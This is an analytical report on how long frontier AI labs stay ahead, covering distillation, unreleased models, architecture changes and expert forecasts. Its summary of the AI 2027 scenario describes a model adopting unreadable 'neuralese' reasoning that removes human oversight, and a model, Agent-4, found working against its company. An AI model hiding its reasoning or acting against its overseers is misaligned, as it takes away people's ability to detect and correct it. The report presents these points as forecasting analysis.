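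Copying on this scale would cost little compared with training a frontier model. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $160,000. The follower would still need a good pretrained model to train on those answers. Because a model trained this way normally can't surpass the one it copies, distillation shortens the leader's lead without putting the follower ahead.

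Leading labs have tried to obstruct distillation. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which withheld the most useful material for training a copy. According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 has filters for requests that look like distillation, as well as filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

So far, such measures have had no clear effect on the lags. In the diffusion model described earlier, the leader's calendar lead cannot settle above 1/*s*, where *s* is the rate of diffusion, so a steady lag of four months means that *s* is at most 3 a year. The lag alone gives no lower limit on *s*, because a follower that did most of its own research could stay four months behind while copying very little.

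### Leads that public scores miss

All these comparisons use models that outsiders could test. A lab's best model may be unreleased or available only to a few customers.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Epoch listed an early version without a score. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports outside estimates of about 161, which he was told might be slightly too high. The public record at the time was 158.6, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, so Anthropic probably had the strongest announced model two months before Fable 5 gave it the official lead. GPT-5.5 Pro reached about the same score as Mythos Preview 16 days after the Mythos announcement, so OpenAI's 180-day lead in the table may have been two shorter leads.

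The jump at Mythos Preview looked larger on Anthropic's own version of the index, but Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may just have caught up.

Restricted access continued with later models. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that make it suitable for general release, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5, and that the safeguards complicated their scores for Fable 5 because testers could either pass blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures.

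Artificial Analysis saw this fallback on about 8% of its tasks. Suppose the unfiltered model would have solved 60% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 would solve 40%. Scoring the fallback's answers would then lower the overall score by 1.6 percentage points, while counting those tasks as failures would lower it by 4.8. Differences of that size can change which lab appears to lead.

OpenAI has also limited access to GPT-6 Astra's full abilities in one field, cybersecurity, where it says the model meets its Critical threshold. A public comparison of cyber skills would therefore underrate the model, though its scores in mathematics or coding should be less affected.

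Delays before release can hide a lead entirely. The lead that outsiders see is

true lead − (leader's delay − follower's delay).

If a lab finishes a model three months before its rival but tests it for four months, while the rival releases after one, the two models come out on the same day. The leader may have used its model for research during those four months. METR's assessment of Anthropic included three unreleased models, which shows that such periods occur. If a leader allows internal use before safety testing ends, the testing delays its release but also gives it more time as the only lab able to use its best model for research.

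A lead of this kind could keep growing and stay hidden only if release delays grew with it or the lab never released what it had built. Otherwise, the lab's later models would eventually beat their rivals by larger margins. Because those margins would take time to appear, the public record is better evidence about leads in 2024 and 2025 than about any that began to grow in mid-2026.

### Which parts of the design labs have replaced

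Labs have changed much of the Transformer's internal design since Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Closed labs now rarely describe their architectures, so the best evidence comes from the technical reports for open-weight models.

Attention has changed most often, mainly to save memory. The original version runs many attention units side by side, and each stores its own keys and values for every token. In Meta's largest Llama 2 model (2023), each group of eight units shares one set, which cuts the stored data to an eighth. DeepSeek-V2 (2024) compresses keys and values into a short list of numbers that the model expands when needed. DeepSeek reported that the stored data was 93% smaller than in its previous large model.

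DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) also reduced the number of tokens that full attention processes. A small component that uses little compute scores all earlier tokens for relevance, and full attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek added this component to a model it had already trained, which avoided a new pretraining run.

Other developers replaced most of the attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses Gated DeltaNet, the memory-saving alternative described earlier, in three-quarters of its layers, and the larger Qwen3.5 kept this arrangement in 2026. Qwen3.5 scored 147.2 on Epoch's index in February, one point below the best open-weight model of the time. A mostly attention-free model can thus compete with conventional models of its generation, though Qwen3.5 was about 9 points below the best closed model.

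The Chinese company MiniMax went in the opposite direction, from linear attention back to full attention. Its M1 model (June 2025) used linear attention in seven of every eight layers, but M2, released four months later, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax said its hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks but proved weaker at complex reasoning in larger models. It also found the supporting software for linear attention immature. The reversal shows that results from small tests can fail to hold at scale and that a lab can undo an architectural choice within months.

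The layers between the attention layers have changed too. Many are now mixture-of-experts layers, which let a model store more knowledge without a matching rise in computation, because each token uses only part of each layer. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of about a trillion. OpenAI's gpt-oss models (2025), which give a rare view of a leading American lab's designs, also use mixture-of-experts layers.

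A more recent change is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the network. Since the late 2010s, nearly all large models had used Adam or its close relative AdamW, which scale the adjustment to each parameter separately. Muon, an alternative from 2024, treats each table of parameters as a whole. If the average recent adjustment is a matrix *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds its strength in each direction, Muon applies approximately

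*UV*ᵀ.

The Muon optimizer makes all directions in a weight update equally strong, so a few large ones cannot dominate it. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW to reach the same result, and it trained Kimi K2 with a stabilised version of Muon.

The largest effect on the index came from reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's training had the model write several answers to each problem and scored each against the group:

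advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without this training. Labs also moved money and chips to reasoning models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining.

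This was also the only design change that clearly coincided with a change of leader. OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic with o1-mini, by the widest margin in the table. The published changes to attention and optimisers came mostly from Chinese developers with fewer chips, who had more reason to save compute, and none of those changes gave its developer the lead. Leaders may have made similar changes without publishing them.

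### What has stayed, and who made the changes

Three foundations have survived these changes. As far as their developers have disclosed, frontier models still stack Transformer layers. They still learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce error. They are also still pretrained to predict the next token. Some developers have added to that objective, as DeepSeek did when it trained DeepSeek-V3 to predict a further token as well, but none of the leading open-weight developers has dropped it.

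Whether the architecture has stayed the same depends on how one defines a Transformer, because a model with attention in a quarter of its layers is a Transformer by some definitions and a replacement for one by others. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight looped Transformer that reuses its layers. It scored 20 on Artificial Analysis's index, where the leaders had scored 53 in September. The model is small, so its low score is weak evidence against the design.

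The design changes that have lasted are compatible with labs' existing work. A lab can swap the optimiser and keep its data, chips and most of its code. Muon, a newer optimiser, went from a small public contest in training speed to a trillion-parameter model in under a year. Mixture-of-experts layers required much more work, including new ways to spread a model across chips. Shazeer and colleagues demonstrated them at large scale in 2017, but they became standard in leading open-weight models only from about 2024. Muon's quicker adoption could be due to easier switching rather than faster turnover of designs in general, and both changes came before AI agents did much research.

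People also invented these designs. The developers' reports on these attention variants, on Muon and on R1's training credit human researchers and do not attribute any of the main ideas to an AI system. AlphaEvolve contributed to Gemini's training only by making an existing operation faster. After interviewing the people responsible for the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that human research had produced them without significant help from AI.

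That finding covers work done with the weaker models available before April 2026. Anthropic did not publish the advances, and no leading closed lab has described the full design of a model it trained after that date. If AI researchers have since found a better architecture or training method, a lab could already be using it without outsiders knowing.

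## What scenarios and expert judgements add

The public record cannot show what labs have built since mid-2026 or what they will build next. Forecasters try to fill this gap with models and detailed scenarios, and other researchers interview people who work at the labs. Most of this work is about when AI will be able to do AI research. Much less is about which lab will lead, and almost none is about how often labs will replace their designs.

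### A leader that keeps redesigning its AI

In the most detailed prediction, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell a fictional month-by-month story of how an American company, OpenBrain, automates its research. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered their account of 2027 much more speculative than the part up to 2026, and thought that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower.

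"AI 2027" tracks OpenBrain's research speed with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Time in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | Position of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 1.5 | Most are 3 to 9 months behind; DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about 6 months behind |
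| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain withholds its new model from them |
| March 2027 | 4 | DeepCent has a stolen copy of that model |
| June 2027 | 10 | Other American companies approach OpenBrain's January level by July |
| August 2027 | 25 | DeepCent is 2 months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50 | DeepCent is still 2 months behind |

As in the two-lab calculation, acceleration widens OpenBrain's capability gap without lengthening its calendar lead. In mid-2026, DeepCent's six-month lag equals about nine months of algorithmic progress at the pace before automation (6 × 1.5). By August 2027 the lag is only two months, but OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress has risen from 10 to 25 over those two months, so they equal between 20 and 50 months of progress at the pace before automation. The other American companies are still roughly six months behind, within the range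 where they started.

In AI 2027, DeepCent keeps up with OpenBrain because its government's spies copy OpenBrain's model in February 2027 and pass on research secrets until American officials catch the last of them in August. AI 2027 forecasts that the gap will then widen, because DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and faces tighter chip controls. American officials also draft a plan to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. Much of OpenBrain's advantage therefore depends on secrecy, chips and government help, as well as on better automated researchers.

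Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, expects open-source models to fall much further behind. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that the intelligence explosion is so short that, when the leading models pass human level, open models will be only somewhat better than the best models available when he wrote. This seems to imply a lag of a year or more, whereas Epoch AI measured a lag of four months between released models in 2026. The lag could grow that much if developers stopped releasing open models for fear of hacking, as he suggests they might.

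### Replacing readable reasoning

OpenBrain also changes its design quickly. In March 2027, thousands of automated researchers help it develop an alternative to written reasoning.

A language model normally carries its reasoning forward by writing tokens. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits, roughly as much as one of the numbers inside the network. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's new model instead passes several thousand of these numbers back to its early layers, in a format called "neuralese". This format can carry more than 1,000 times as much information per step, but people cannot read it.

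Neuralese makes pretraining less efficient. An ordinary model can practise predicting every token of a text at once, because it already has the whole text. A neuralese model has to process the text one token at a time, because each step needs the internal numbers from the step before. *AI 2027* guesses that this is why leading labs had not adopted neuralese by 2025. It forecasts that neuralese will become worthwhile by April 2027, as techniques improve and labs do more of their training after pretraining.

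Automation thus helps OpenBrain switch by reducing both the compute penalty and the labour. OpenBrain goes ahead even though it loses a safety tool. Researchers used to read the model's reasoning directly, but now they have to ask the model to summarise it. AI 2027 accepts that the first AI systems to automate research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make misaligned goals much easier to notice.

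In AI 2027, scarce compute still limits how much OpenBrain redesigns its models. From June it avoids giant new training runs and keeps adding reinforcement learning to its existing model, so September's Agent-4 has the same pretraining setup as the March model. By then research is so fast that this approach is nearing its limits. Agent-4's planned successor has a substantially different architecture, which the scenario calls arguably a new paradigm.

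In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team then finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to bring back the older model and use it to design a transparent replacement. Although OpenBrain has almost unlimited research labour, its managers hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

"Plateau", one of the stories in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, starts from a different assumption and reaches a different outcome. A shortage of data holds back progress, and American investment stalls. By 2027 the frontier has shifted to smaller, cheaper models that run locally, and Europe has taken the chance to build on open-source work. Designs change because scaling up the old ones stops being worthwhile, and this doesn't require automated researchers. Both scenarios help readers work out what would follow from their starting assumptions, but neither is evidence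 that its assumption is true.

### How the forecasts have moved

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that could do all of this, but their median dates were later. They have since revised their forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 they moved their median for a superhuman coder about a year and a half later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure its authors later raised to about 75%.

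That average covers very different results. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts points out that, by the authors' own estimate, the productivity gain from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had kept up with the predictions much better. One of the authors replied that labs' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. But the productivity gain is the most relevant of these measures to whether better models help a lab pull ahead.

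Their dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers. It estimates how long the gain over working without AI takes to double. If engineers are now 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, one doubling makes them twice as fast and the next three times as fast. The new methods made the dates only slightly earlier.

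The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simple extrapolations put the arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. In runs of their fuller model that matched the present pace, the median was February 2027, but it was later in runs that also matched May's slower pace.

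The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasters calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. But METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, progress without AI would be between 1.06 and 1.4 times as fast as before. AI would then be multiplying the speed of progress by between about 1.2 (1.3/1.06) and 2.1 (3/1.4). The forecast therefore depends heavily on an uncertain measurement of one company.

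Other forecasters were responding to the same measurement in METR's report, so their forecasts do not independently confirm it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

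We can't tell from these dates who would lead. According to the November update, China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, which suggests that the leader's head start could be short. A follower with the stolen recipe would have the leader's methods but would still need just as many chips to use them.

### Whether labs will share their best researchers

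For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of frontier labs, and asked whether a lab would release a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such a model for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on matters such as the company's culture or government intervention.

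In 12 interviews, people argued that a release would help competitors, and in 10, that serving customers would use up compute the lab needed for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a lab might gain more by using the model than by selling access to it.

The pressure to earn money also came up in ten interviews. A start-up founder said labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, so holding back a model is expensive. Another participant described a compromise in which a lab keeps its largest model private and sells smaller ones trained to imitate it. The lab could then earn revenue while its rivals worked with weaker AI researchers.

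Most people Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought labs' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, whose start-up Mechanize makes data for training AI to do software engineering, said labs were not releasing better models because they did not have any. Since then, labs have restricted hacking abilities more than research abilities. Anthropic's public Fable shares coding and research skills with the restricted Mythos, and customers can still use much of them.

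The interview counts are a poor guide to opinion across AI research. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and they used Claude to sort answers into categories. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than lab staff, so a different mix of participants could have changed the totals. Lab staff see unreleased work, but they are judging companies whose success may affect their careers and wealth.

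Some of the participants' assumptions already look doubtful. Most described a gradual path from coding assistants to autonomous researchers, and one lab scientist thought a model that was very good at coding would need little more to be good at AI research. But in the later experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents handled all the engineering and failed to choose what to do next, so skill at coding evidently did not guarantee good research decisions. Stronger models may make better ones.

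### Disagreement about what automation will change

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that would level off much earlier.

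The report describes four ways AI-automated research could go. In an "explosion", AI takes over more and more research, and the faster pace soon removes any remaining bottleneck. In a "fizzle", automation also spreads, but the resulting discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating. In a case based on Amdahl's law, AI takes over coding and experiments while people still have to invent new research programmes. In an "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

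Toner and colleagues do not apply these cases to design turnover, but the cases have different implications for it. If people still had to invent new research programmes, automation could make refinements very easy to produce without making new architectures much more common. If progress kept creating work for human experts, those experts could still take valuable knowledge to rival labs.

New data may not settle the disagreement between people who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress, because both groups can explain away contrary evidence. If models have trouble using a mouse and keyboard, the first group could call it a sign of limited intelligence, and the second could reply that the models only need better software tools. The workshop can help observers identify the points of disagreement, but its participants' opinions do not show which side is right.

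### What scarce compute means for a rival

Toner and colleagues expect that if research becomes highly automated, the labs with the most compute will benefit most, because those labs can run more automated researchers or run them faster. They also warn that open-weight models might no longer follow closely behind the frontier.

Erdil, too, told Transformer that automating research effort would be useful but would not drive enormous progress by itself. *AI 2027* includes a milder version of this limit. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast as a person, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September, its AI researchers are better than any human, but experiments still limit their progress.

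The compute shortage also slows the follower more in the scenario than it would under the square-root rule used earlier. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at about half its pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to the shortage. The square-root rule would allow about 71% of the pace. In the diffusion model with *s* at 2 a year, moving at half the pace gives a steady lag of three months, while 71% gives less than two. The scenario's prediction that DeepCent will fall further behind therefore depends partly on how strongly experiments limit research.

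Serving customers can make a follower's compute shortage worse. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 25, and each needs 15 for its customers. The leader then has 85 for research and the follower has 10, so a fourfold advantage in total compute becomes an 8.5-fold advantage in research compute. Under the square-root rule, the steady lag grows from three months to about four. A follower can keep more of its compute for research by releasing its model's weights and letting other companies run the model on their own chips, but it may then earn less.

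### Questions that experts rarely get

Expert forecasts of automated research have a short record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that too few forecasts have resolved to judge how well calibrated forecasters are. They also say that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

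The forecasters are also not fully independent of one another. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped write the CSET report, and both worked with Kokotajlo and Lifland on a later scenario, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the RAND review. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes agreement between these works weaker evidence than if they had been written independently.

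Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic has passed that threshold if one counts all the work in which Claude does large parts of the task (over 90%), but not if one counts only the work that Claude leads (26%).

Forecasters have asked even less about AI designs. Field and colleagues' interviews covered the path to automation, deployment decisions, and risks and governance. The workshop's list of indicators includes the share of compute used for AI-designed experiments, but not how often labs replace an architecture or training method. *AI 2027* predicts a specific change of design, but it is a single scenario and gives no probability for that change.

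Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different conditions, and this approach would work for both the leading lab's lead and the replacement of AI designs. Forecasters could estimate how soon another lab will overtake today's leader on a public index if AI comes to lead half of the leader's research. They could also estimate how likely the leader's next main model is to use the same kind of attention and still reason in readable text. Anyone could check the first forecast against published scores, but outsiders could check the second only if the lab disclosed its design.
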